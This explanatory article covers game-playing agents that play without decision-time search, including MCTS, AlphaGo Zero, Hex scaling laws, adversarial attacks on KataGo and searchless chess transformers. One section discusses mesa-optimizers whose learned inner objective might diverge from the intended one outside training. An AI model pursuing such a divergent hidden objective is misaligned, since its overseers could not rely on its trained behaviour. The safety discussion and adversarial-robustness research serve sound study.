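# Expert-level game agents that play without explicit search

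## What it means to play without search

Some game-playing programs play as well as expert humans or better without exploring future moves before they act. A trained neural network takes the position as input, and its output determines the move. For most of the history of computer game playing, programs relied on search. In the classic design, which *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, a search function runs through possible continuations and an evaluation function scores the positions it reaches. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this design. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, added neural networks but still used search.

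The exceptions, which play without search, come from very different games. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network on evaluations from Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays the real-time video game StarCraft II.

### A position with three legal moves

Such programs use two kinds of network. A policy network turns a position into probabilities over the moves. A value network estimates the expected result, either for a position (a state-value) or for a particular move in it (an action-value). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go with a single network that outputs both a policy and a value. The value ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win,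 with 0 for a draw.

Suppose White's king is in check and White has three legal moves. Move A captures the checking rook with the queen, move B moves the king, and move C blocks with a bishop. The policy network gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.30 and C 0.10, so a program that plays the most probable move captures the rook. Another program might run the value network on the position after each move and play the move with the highest value for White. If the values are +0.30, +0.20 and −0.10, it also captures the rook. But the capture is a blunder, because the queen was guarding White's king and Black now has a check that leads to mate.

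Decision-time search, called "search" from here on, is code outside the network that explores possible continuations before each move. A common form is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. It builds a tree of continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation follows a selection rule down the tree from the current position, adds a new position at the end of its path, estimates how good that position is, and updates every move along the path with that estimate. Plaat writes that early Go programs got the estimate by playing random moves until the game ended. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later version in which a value network supplies the estimate.

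The selection rule decides where the effort goes. The usual one today, known as PUCT and written out in *OptionZero* (2025), follows the move with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Q(a) is the average of the estimates from simulations through move a. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(a) is its visit count (how often the search has tried it), and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The table uses c = 1.25, the first of two constants in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020); the other hardly matters in a search this small. An unvisited move has Q = 0. In the first simulation, every score is zero and the search tries the most probable move.

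| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Estimate brought back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | A | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.18 | B | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.22 | B | +0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | B | +0.20 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.28 | B | +0.20 |

The second simulation follows A again and goes one ply further (a ply is one move by one player), to Black's check, where the value network returns −0.90. The average for A drops from +0.30 to −0.30, and the search turns to B, whose estimates hold up. After six simulations, the visit counts for A, B and C are 2, 4 and 0, and the program plays B. It chooses the move with the most visits rather than the best average because, as Plaat points out, a high average may rest on very few simulations. C has not been visited yet, but its score has risen from 0.13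 to 0.28, and the search will eventually try it.

The search used the same network but applied it two plies deeper, where the danger was easier to recognise. If the mate had been ten plies deep, six simulations would have missed it too. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this kind of search converges to the minimax value, the result under best play by both sides, but only as the number of simulations grows without limit.

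### Where search begins

The number of positions a program evaluates before a move gives a rough scale. One pass through a policy network is the minimum. One evaluation per legal move comes to about thirty in chess, on the average that Ruoss and colleagues use. For a modest search, they gave AlphaZero 400 simulations; Plaat puts a typical MCTS at 1,000 to 10,000. In its 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute per move and searched 80,000 positions a second, which makes about 4.8 million positions. Stockfish, at 70 million a second, could get through some 4.2 billion. (The two counts measure different amounts of work, since a pass through AlphaZero's deep network costs far more than the handcrafted formula that Stockfish used at the time.)

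A searchless agent, as the term is used below, acts from its network's output without searching at decision time, though it may evaluate each legal move once. This definition is open to objection, because a program that makes each legal move on an internal board and scores the results does look one ply ahead, using ordinary code to produce the positions. A network that predicts action-values avoids the objection because it takes the position and the candidate move together as input. Neither program considers the opponent's reply, which was the whole problem with move A. Searchless agents can also differ in strength depending on which network output they use. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero played better when it applied its value output to every legal move than when it used its policy output alone. A result for "the network without search" therefore needs a note on which of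 these two methods was used.

### In training, and inside the network

A program that plays without search may still owe its strength to one. AlphaZero learns by self-play, from games against itself, and runs MCTS for every move of those games. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

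Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the result the network predicted. The vector **p** holds the policy probabilities, and **π** holds the share of visits each move received in the search. The last term keeps the parameters small. In the example above, **π** would be one third for A, two thirds for B and zero for C, while **p** is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the update shifts probability from A to B. After enough such updates, the policy network may well choose B in similar positions without search.

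Distillation means training a network to reproduce the output of a stronger or slower system. Ruoss and colleagues used it to train their chess network on Stockfish's output. An agent that plays without search doesn't have to be distilled from a system that searches, since AlphaStar used no tree search even in training.

The network may also do some planning internally. Learned look-ahead is computation inside the network that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. No programmer wrote it, and it leaves no search tree to read. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) reports signs of it in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero. The researchers studied look-ahead along a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, as search ordinarily does.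 The network can do only a limited amount of planning, because a position passes through its 15 layers once, whereas a tree search can run for as long as the clock allows.

Some designs don't fit neatly into these categories. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, searches a tree of positions predicted by a network, without using the rules of the game. Ordinary code still runs the search, so this is decision-time search. TreeQN is harder to classify because its planning happens inside the network, but its designers built the tree search in rather than leaving the network to learn it. Papers on reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) also distinguish model-based agents, which have a model that predicts the consequences of actions, from model-free agents, which don't. A model-free agent has no model for outside code to search with, but its network may still have learned to plan internally.

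### Why AI safety researchers ask

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer. Training selects networks by their results and doesn't specify the inner objective, so they worry that this objective could agree with the intended one throughout training but differ from it in new situations. They expect training to favor mesa-optimizers most strongly when situations vary widely, and they use a toy model to show why. Let P be the total optimization effort in training, N the number of situations that each need a different policy, x the optimization that the network performs when it acts, and f(x) the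 training effort needed to build that ability. Each situation then gets (P − f(x))/N + x. As N grows, the first term shrinks and x counts for more. Their examples of tasks with such varied situations include chess and Go, where new positions keep arising.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest a possible remedy. Hard-coded optimization, such as MCTS, might reduce the benefit of learning to optimize, because the explicit search already does the optimizing. They also argue that a plain network agent trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. Together, these remarks make searchless experts a natural test case, because removing the outer search should increase the pressure to learn an inner one. Both remarks are conjectures, and the first looks shaky for programs of AlphaZero's type. Their training rewards the policy network for reproducing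 what the search found, which creates pressure to plan internally even while the outer search is present. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so a bottle cap that reliably keeps water in is not one. Match results can therefore show whether strong play survives without search, but not whether the network plans internally, since an expert network might rely entirely on recognised patterns and a weak one might plan.

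### Reading an Elo rating

Claims about playing strength mostly come as Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score in a game, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

For a player rated 2400 against one rated 2200, the exponent is −0.5, the power of ten is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) equates the same gap with a 75% chance of winning. A 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 0.91. An expected score of 0.76 means about 76 wins in 100 games of Go, where draws hardly occur, but in chess it could also mean 52 wins and 48 draws. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the chess scale relative to those for shogi and Go, so a gain of 100 points is a different achievement in each game.

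Ratings are also meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them. On the website Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues' largest network earned a blitz (fast game) rating of 2895 against humans but 2299 against bots. If the two ratings were on the same scale, a player with the higher one would be expected to score about 97% against a player with the lower. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations without deciding between them. First, humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and benefit when the network fails to finish off a won game. Second, most humans on the site rarely play bots, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. Third, the network occasionally makes tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than humans do.

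Tournaments between engines form another rating pool, with a zero point chosen by the organisers. Ruoss and colleagues set the scale of their tournament by assigning their network the 2299 rating it had earned against bots, so its tournament rating of 2299 does not independently confirm that figure. Thinking time also affects the rating of an engine that searches. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaZero at one second per move during its training and later plotted its strength against thinking time. More time does not strengthen a policy network, because a second pass over the same position returns the same probabilities as the first.

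## Go and Hex: how much training replaces tree search

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, learned Go without any records of human games. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and score by surrounding territory and capturing enemy stones. DeepMind rated both the full program and its network playing without search. The difference between the two ratings is an early measure of how much a network can learn from the search that trained it.

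### The AlphaGo Zero training loop

Training starts from a network with random parameters, whose first moves are therefore random too. As *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes it, the system then runs through four steps over and over, with the steps overlapping in time:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before every move, it guides an MCTS of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
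2. The visit counts determine the move. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program draws a move at random in proportion to the visits, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move. Some random noise in the network's probabilities for the current position makes the search try moves that the network would otherwise dismiss.
3. The system stores every position with its visit shares and the eventual winner. Training samples positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network to reduce the loss given in the previous section.
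4. After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the current best one, both with search. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

The loop works because the search usually finds a better move than the network would play alone, so the network has a stronger player to imitate. As the network improves, the same 1,600 simulations find even better moves for it to learn from. An earlier Atari system by Guo and colleagues also trained a network on the output of MCTS, but its search didn't use the network, so the training target never improved. Loops like AlphaGo Zero's are also known as expert iteration.

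DeepMind ran the loop twice. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The second used a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million. Silver and colleagues then generalised the method to chess and shogi as AlphaZero.

### One pass against a full search

DeepMind entered the network from the 40-day run, combined with tree search, in a tournament that gave every program five seconds per move. In that time, the search could have run about 20,000 simulations with the smaller network and presumably fewer with the larger one. DeepMind also entered the network without search, playing the move its policy output rated most probable. The full program earned a rating of 5,185, and the network alone earned 3,055.

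The gap of 2,130 points gives the network an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{2130/400}} \approx 0.000005$$

or one win in about 211,000 games. Nobody played that many games. A rating gap of this size rests on chains of results through programs of intermediate strength, and a small error in the gap changes the odds a lot. If the true gap were 200 points smaller, the network would win one game in about 67,000. Either way, it had no practical chance against its own search.

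AlphaGo Zero's network did much better against older programs. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, rated 3,144 in the same tournament, running its search on 176 GPUs. The formula gives the network an expected score of 0.37 against it. Two years of progress in training had therefore brought a single pass through a network close to the strength of a program that beat a professional using search. Against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, the network's expected score drops to 0.02.

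AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, capturing sequences that may run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them early. A person reads out a ladder one forced move at a time, which is easy for a search but probably hard for a network that has to judge the outcome in one pass. The network in KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in the AlphaZero style, receives information about ladders as part of its input.

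*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates the strength of the best KataGo network of the time on the scale of goratings.org, a site that rates professional players. The network's estimated rating was about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. It rose to about 3,063 with eight simulations per move, within the world's top 500, and to about 4,500 with 512 simulations, more than 600 points above the best human. The paper places the threshold for superhuman play at around 128 simulations.

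These figures are less solid than they look. The estimate starts from ELF OpenGo, another Go program, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and reaches KataGo through several comparisons between programs, assuming each time that rating differences add up. An independent check gave a similar answer for the network alone: on the Go server KGS, bots playing without search ranked among Europe's top 100 players. (Wang and colleagues also call the searchless network "competitive with top professionals", which is more generous than their own estimate.)

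### Jones's experiments with Hex

Measuring how much extra training would make up for a missing search requires many agents with different amounts of training, each tested with different amounts of search. Two ratings for one program are not enough. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, ran this experiment on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides with an unbroken chain wins.

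Hex suited the purpose because the board can grow without any change to the rules, and the rules are simple enough to run very fast on a graphics processor. An existing program, MoHex, can also play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and give every weaker agent a negative rating that shows how far it is from perfect play.

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with his own version of AlphaZero. He varied training compute by changing the number of layers (one to eight), the number of neurons per layer (one to 1,024) and the length of the run. Including copies saved during training, there were 2,800 agents. Each pair of agents on the same board size played 1,024 games, with each agent playing each colour in half of them because moving first is an advantage in Hex. All the agents used a 64-node search, both in training and in these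 matches. The best agents matched MoHex. Training took about 500 GPU-hours, far less than AlphaGo Zero used.

For each board size, Jones then took the best rating reached with each amount of training compute. The resulting curves have the same shape on every board: flat at the level of random play, then a straight climb, then flat again at perfect play. With b for the length of the board's side and C for training compute in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), the fit is

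$$\text{climb} = 510\,\log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400$$

$$\text{floor} = 570 - 270\,b$$

The predicted rating is the value of the climb, kept between the floor and zero. On a 9×9 board, 10¹⁵ FLOPs of training give 7,650 − 3,870 − 4,400, or −620. Ten times as much gives −110, and the curve reaches perfect play at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Each additional row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. (The floor is less certain than the climb. Jones's text has random play falling 500 points further behind perfect play with each board size, while the fitted value is 270.)

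Jones summarizes the slope by saying that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. He notes that the odds are the same in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. The fitted slope is slightly steeper, with a doubling of compute adding 154 Elo points, equivalent to winning 71% of games.

### Trading search for training

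Jones then took agents trained on the 9×9 board and varied only the size of their search tree during play, from 1 node to 512. The same network played much better with a larger tree, and its strength followed an S-shaped curve as the tree grew. Among agents with equal ratings, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15. This relationship holds down to a tree with one node, which involves no search.

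Let T be the compute spent on each move. Since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, the exchange at a fixed rating R is

$$\log_{10} T = k(R) - 1.18\,\log_{10} C$$

where k(R) is a constant that rises with the rating. Take the agent above, which reaches −620 with 10¹⁵ FLOPs of training and a 64-node search. If the cost per node stays the same, ten times more training reduces the search it needs to 64/15, or about four nodes. To play without search at the same strength, it needs 64^(1/1.18) times the original training, which is about 34 times, or 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. That is twice the training that brings an agent with a 64-node search to perfect play, and it leaves the searchless agent with an expected score of only about 3% against a perfect player.

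Replacing search with training saves compute only if the agent plays enough moves, because training happens once and search runs on every move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fitted a new curve to some of Jones's data, estimates that search takes about 4.12 million FLOPs per node for a network with two layers of 128 neurons. Cutting the search from 64 nodes to four would therefore save about 250 million FLOPs per move. The extra training takes 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, so the agent would need about 36 million moves to recover it, or nearly 900,000 games even if every game filled the board. Extra training may make sense for a developer who serves millions of players, but not for one who wants a single strong game.

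The rate surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take much less compute during play than in training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions that might come up.

Every Hex agent in the study learned from games played with a 64-node search, so more training also meant more search, with the results stored in the network's parameters. Jones trained no agents without search. His exchange rate therefore describes moving search from play into training, and doesn't show that Hex agents can do without search altogether.

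### From small boards to large games

Jones's curves for small boards predicted those for larger ones well, and the error shrank as he included more board sizes in the fit. But these predictions covered only training compute, with the search fixed at 64 nodes. He measured the exchange between training and search only on the 9×9 board, with trees of at most 512 nodes. The study has no data on whether the factor of 15 would grow or shrink on larger boards.

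Applied to AlphaGo Zero, the formula implies that replacing a search of 1,600 simulations would take about 530 times more training, which would extend the 40-day run to 58 years on the same hardware. This is a long extrapolation from Hex, and the formula may not hold for Go. Nine-by-nine Hex is small enough that a network can get close to perfect play in under three hours of training on one graphics card, which leaves few mistakes for a search to correct. Nobody knows how far the best Go programs are from perfect play. If they still have much room to improve, extra training can strengthen the network both with and without search, so the gap between the two may not close.

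A larger board may also favour search because threats can depend on stones further apart. Connecting the sides of a 19×19 Hex board, for example, takes a longer chain than on a 9×9 board. Working out such threats may take more steps than one pass through a network allows. Jones didn't test this. He warned that the smooth curves could be peculiar to Hex, with its simple rules, and said he was keen to see other games tried.

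Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, later trained AlphaZero agents on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to line up five tokens and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They calculated ratings from matches within pools of 1,326 and 714 agents. Strength again rose predictably with training compute, and also with network size, and the exponents for the two games were nearly identical. This is some evidence against Jones's worry about Hex, though both games are simple enough that the solvers used as benchmarks play Connect Four perfectly and Pentago almost perfectly.

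Neumann and Gros express strength as a number γ, defined so that the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their γ values. Elo is 400 times the logarithm of γ, so if a rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, C, then γ follows a power law in C. Jones's slope of 510 points makes γ proportional to C^1.28, while his toy game would make it proportional to C. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such laws let a developer calculate in advance the best network size for a given training budget. The Connect Four and Pentago laws concern training and network size, so the evidence for the exchange rate between training and search still comes from 9×9 Hex.

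It is still unclear why such regular curves appear. One theory from research on language models starts from Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency falls off as a power of its rank, so a few items are very common and most are rare. If a model learns the common items first, its performance can improve along a power law. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* found that the positions in AlphaZero's games also follow Zipf's law. The tree structure of board games produces this pattern because every game starts from the same position, while most later positions rarely recur. If AlphaZero also learns the common positions first, its network should be least reliable in rare ones, where search might be most needed. An opponent who steers the game into such positions would then be unusually dangerous.

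### Attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues built such opponents. They trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It learned with an AlphaZero-style loop, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself and trained only on its own moves. Its tree search took KataGo's replies from KataGo's network.

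Go ends when both players pass, and their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's own training compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used eight simulations per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, although it recovered to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly. A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped the attack completely.

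The researchers trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place, and it found a deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary cost 14% as much to train as KataGo and still loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the trick from its games and used it without computer help to beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move. (A visit here is one simulation.)

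More search made KataGo harder to beat but never made it safe. The table includes later versions that had been through defensive training, and its last five rows are results from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). The attacks received different amounts of training, so the fairest comparisons are between rows with the same KataGo version and attack.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
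|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring capture | No search | 100% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring capture | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring capture | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring capture | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring capture, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring capture, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more such training | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
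| December 2023, more such training | Ring capture, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more such training | Ring capture, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring capture, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring capture, new adversary | 512 | 81% |

Even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of the time with only 600 visits of its own. A likely reason is that KataGo's search evaluates positions with the same network that misjudges the ring. As with the ten-ply mate in the earlier chess example, the search detects the danger only if it gets close enough to the capture for the network's estimate to change.

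As search increased from 4,096 to ten million visits, the adversary's odds of winning fell from 36:1 to 2.6:1. By the Elo formula, the adversary lost about 460 points, or 135 for each tenfold increase in search. Wang and colleagues' estimate for an older KataGo network against ordinary opponents works out to about 490 points per tenfold increase. So search adds robustness, but at little more than a quarter of the rate at which it adds ordinary strength.

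That fraction is rough. The result at ten million visits comes from 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be between 57% and 84%, which would put the gain between 100 and 170 points. KataGo also had to divide its largest searches among many parallel threads, which weakens play at a given number of visits. Elo is used here only to convert the odds between two players into points. It doesn't work as a general rating for these players, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

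KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a KataGo that used just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began winning again with a slightly different version of the attack. Tseng and colleagues found more variants that beat later networks, along with a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. More search makes the gift attack much less effective but weakens the ring attacks less.

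Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's compute, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached professional level but also lost to ring attacks. That rules out the convolutional design as the cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play itself, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

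Search did increase the compute needed to develop attacks. When Tseng and colleagues raised the victim's search from 256 to 1,024 visits, training a successful adversary took slightly more than four times the compute, largely because each practice game required more. A searchless agent lacks this protection, and defensive training may also help it less. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo usually beat the previous round's adversary when it had at least 16 visits per move, but at extremely low visit counts it stayed vulnerable even to attacks it had trained against. However, KataGo's network was trained to guide a search, and these experiments did not include a network designed to play alone, which might have different weaknesses.

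## Chess: networks that choose a move without searching

Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks to play without search. They wanted to find out how closely a network could reproduce Stockfish's evaluations, and how well it would then play.

### Fifteen billion evaluations

ChessBench is a published dataset of 15.3 billion action-values for chess moves. It covers about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the move's value. A single Stockfish process would take about 24 years to do this.

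Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A formula from Lichess converts a score of c centipawns into a winning percentage:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, three pawns 75% and ten pawns 98%. Where Stockfish found a forced mate, the label is 100%, whether the mate takes two moves or twelve. Giving every forced mate the same label later caused problems in won positions.

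Ruoss and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 points wide, and the network predicts the percentage by giving each bin a probability. If Stockfish rates a move at 75.1%, the training target spreads the probability over the bin from 75.0% to 75.8% and its neighbours, so training penalizes a prediction that is slightly off less than one that is far off. The largest network is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with 270 million parameters in 16 layers.

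### Three training targets

ChessBench allows three kinds of training, each with a different way of choosing a move. The puzzle scores in the table come from small networks with about 9 million parameters. A Lichess puzzle is a position with a known solution, and a network solves it only by finding every move of that solution.

| Target | Input | Output | Choice of move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
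| Action-value | Position and one candidate move | Value of the move | Evaluate every legal move and play the highest | 83.3% |
| State-value | Position | Value for the side to move | Evaluate the position after every legal move and play the one that is worst for the opponent | 77.5% |
| Behavioural cloning | Position | Probabilities over 1,968 possible moves | Play the most probable legal move | 65.7% |

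For the action-value network, the choice in position s is

$$\hat a(s) = \arg\max_{a}\sum_{z} z\,P(z \mid s,a)$$

where a runs over the legal moves, z is the percentage that a bin stands for and P is the probability the network gives that bin. Only behavioural cloning, which copies Stockfish's preferred move, needs a single evaluation per move. The other two need about thirty.

The networks trained on action-values may have done best simply because they had more data. Each position supplies one state-value and one best move, but about thirty action-values. Ruoss and colleagues trained all three kinds of network on equal amounts of data, and the results largely confirmed this explanation. Behavioural cloning is also at a disadvantage because its labels name only the best move and don't show how bad the others are.

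The researchers also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles, against 54.7% with two layers. The four-layer network was an exception, solving only 40.5%. A deeper network can carry out more steps in sequence, so some depth would help if the network plans internally. But depth would also help a network that only recognises complicated patterns, so the experiment can't show whether the network plans.

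### Strength with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues entered their networks in a tournament against AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, with 400 games between each pair of players. AlphaZero and Leela each competed in three forms.

| Player | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | One evaluation per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
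| AlphaZero, policy | One evaluation | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value | One evaluation per legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy | One evaluation | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value | One evaluation per legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 50 ms of search per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
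| Stockfish, free use of its time | 1.5 s of search per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The transformer is 412 Elo points behind the version of Stockfish that supplied its labels, which gives it an expected score of about 9% against that version. Going from 9 million parameters to 136 million added 234 points, but doubling the size from there added only 40. If every further doubling also added 40, the network would need over 270 billion parameters to match Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether more scaling would close the gap or whether a different design is needed.

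The two versions of Stockfish use about the same total time per position. The labelling version has to divide that time equally among all legal moves, including hopeless ones, and is 224 points weaker.

For AlphaZero and Leela, the table compares the same network with and without search. Searching with 400 simulations raises AlphaZero's rating 693 points above its policy output alone and 478 above its value output alone. For Leela, the gains are 566 and 440 points, so its policy alone has an expected score of about 4% against the same network with search. AlphaGo Zero's policy was 2,130 points weaker without search, but its search was much larger, and draws reduce rating differences in chess.

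Puzzle-solving is a poor guide to playing strength. The transformer solves almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but its rating is 171 points lower. Leela's policy solves many fewer than the transformer and plays equally well. A game depends on dozens of quiet decisions as well as the kind of critical moves that puzzles test.

### Repetitions and won positions

A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The transformer receives only the current position, so it can't detect a repetition. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule outside the network that sets a move's value to 50% if the move would make a position occur for the third time. The rule checks only one move ahead, so an opponent can still steer the game towards a forced repetition.

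The network can also be slow to finish won games, because every forced mate has the label 100%, whether it is short or long. In one game against a human, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three but gave a check that led to mate in five. That move still wins, but the network keeps no record of the mating sequence and may start a different one on the next move. This prolongs the game and creates more chances for a mistake.

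The repair applies when the network rates each of its top five moves above 99%. The program then uses Stockfish to confirm that all five are winning and plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. The agent does use search in these positions, but only after the network has reached a winning position by itself. The main results don't show how many points the repair added.

### The grandmaster label

Ruoss and colleagues describe the largest network's blitz rating of 2895 against humans as grandmaster level. On the same site, the version of Stockfish that labelled the training data earned only 2713 against bots, although it is clearly the stronger player. The network's rating against humans is therefore a poor guide to its strength against other opponents.

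Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, reject the label and prefer "master". They point out that networks of this kind have been tested against humans only in fast games on Lichess and in a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Online ratings also run well above ratings from games played in person, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where players have hours. Their objection seems right, because people play better with more time to think and a searchless network does not, so fast games favour the network.

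### Leela's networks and Chessformer

Another objection in 2024 was that DeepMind's network might not be the strongest one that plays without search. In the online discussion *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, one participant said the network was surely the furthest anyone had got, and another replied that Leela's latest networks had much stronger policy and value outputs. The tournament above, from the revised paper, supports the reply. Leela's policy matched DeepMind's transformer while using one evaluation instead of about thirty, and Leela's value output was 119 points ahead of the transformer.

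Ruoss and colleagues accept that Leela's networks are stronger, but note that the Leela project aims for playing strength and adapts its design to chess. Their own study tested how well a general-purpose transformer could copy a search algorithm. Leela's networks also receive earlier positions from the game, which helps them avoid repetitions.

One such adaptation changes how a transformer represents the board. Ruoss and colleagues fed the squares to their network as a line of text, which puts opposite corners far apart even though a bishop can cross between them in one move. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, gave their network one input vector per square and let it learn separate relationships for each pair of squares. Their largest network reached a rating of 2347 with one evaluation per move.

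In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) went further by letting these relationships change with the position. Their network compresses the board into a short summary, then uses it to generate a 64-by-64 table for each attention head (a part of the network that passes information between squares). The entries raise or lower how much information each square takes from every other. In one head, the table covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and shifts to king moves near the end. In tests on small networks, this method added 83 points compared with a fixed encoding of the squares.

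The full-size Chessformer has 191 million parameters. It learned from games that Leela had played against itself with a 600-node search before every move, and its policy copies the distribution of moves from that search. So Chessformer is also a distilled search, but of MCTS rather than Stockfish.

| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
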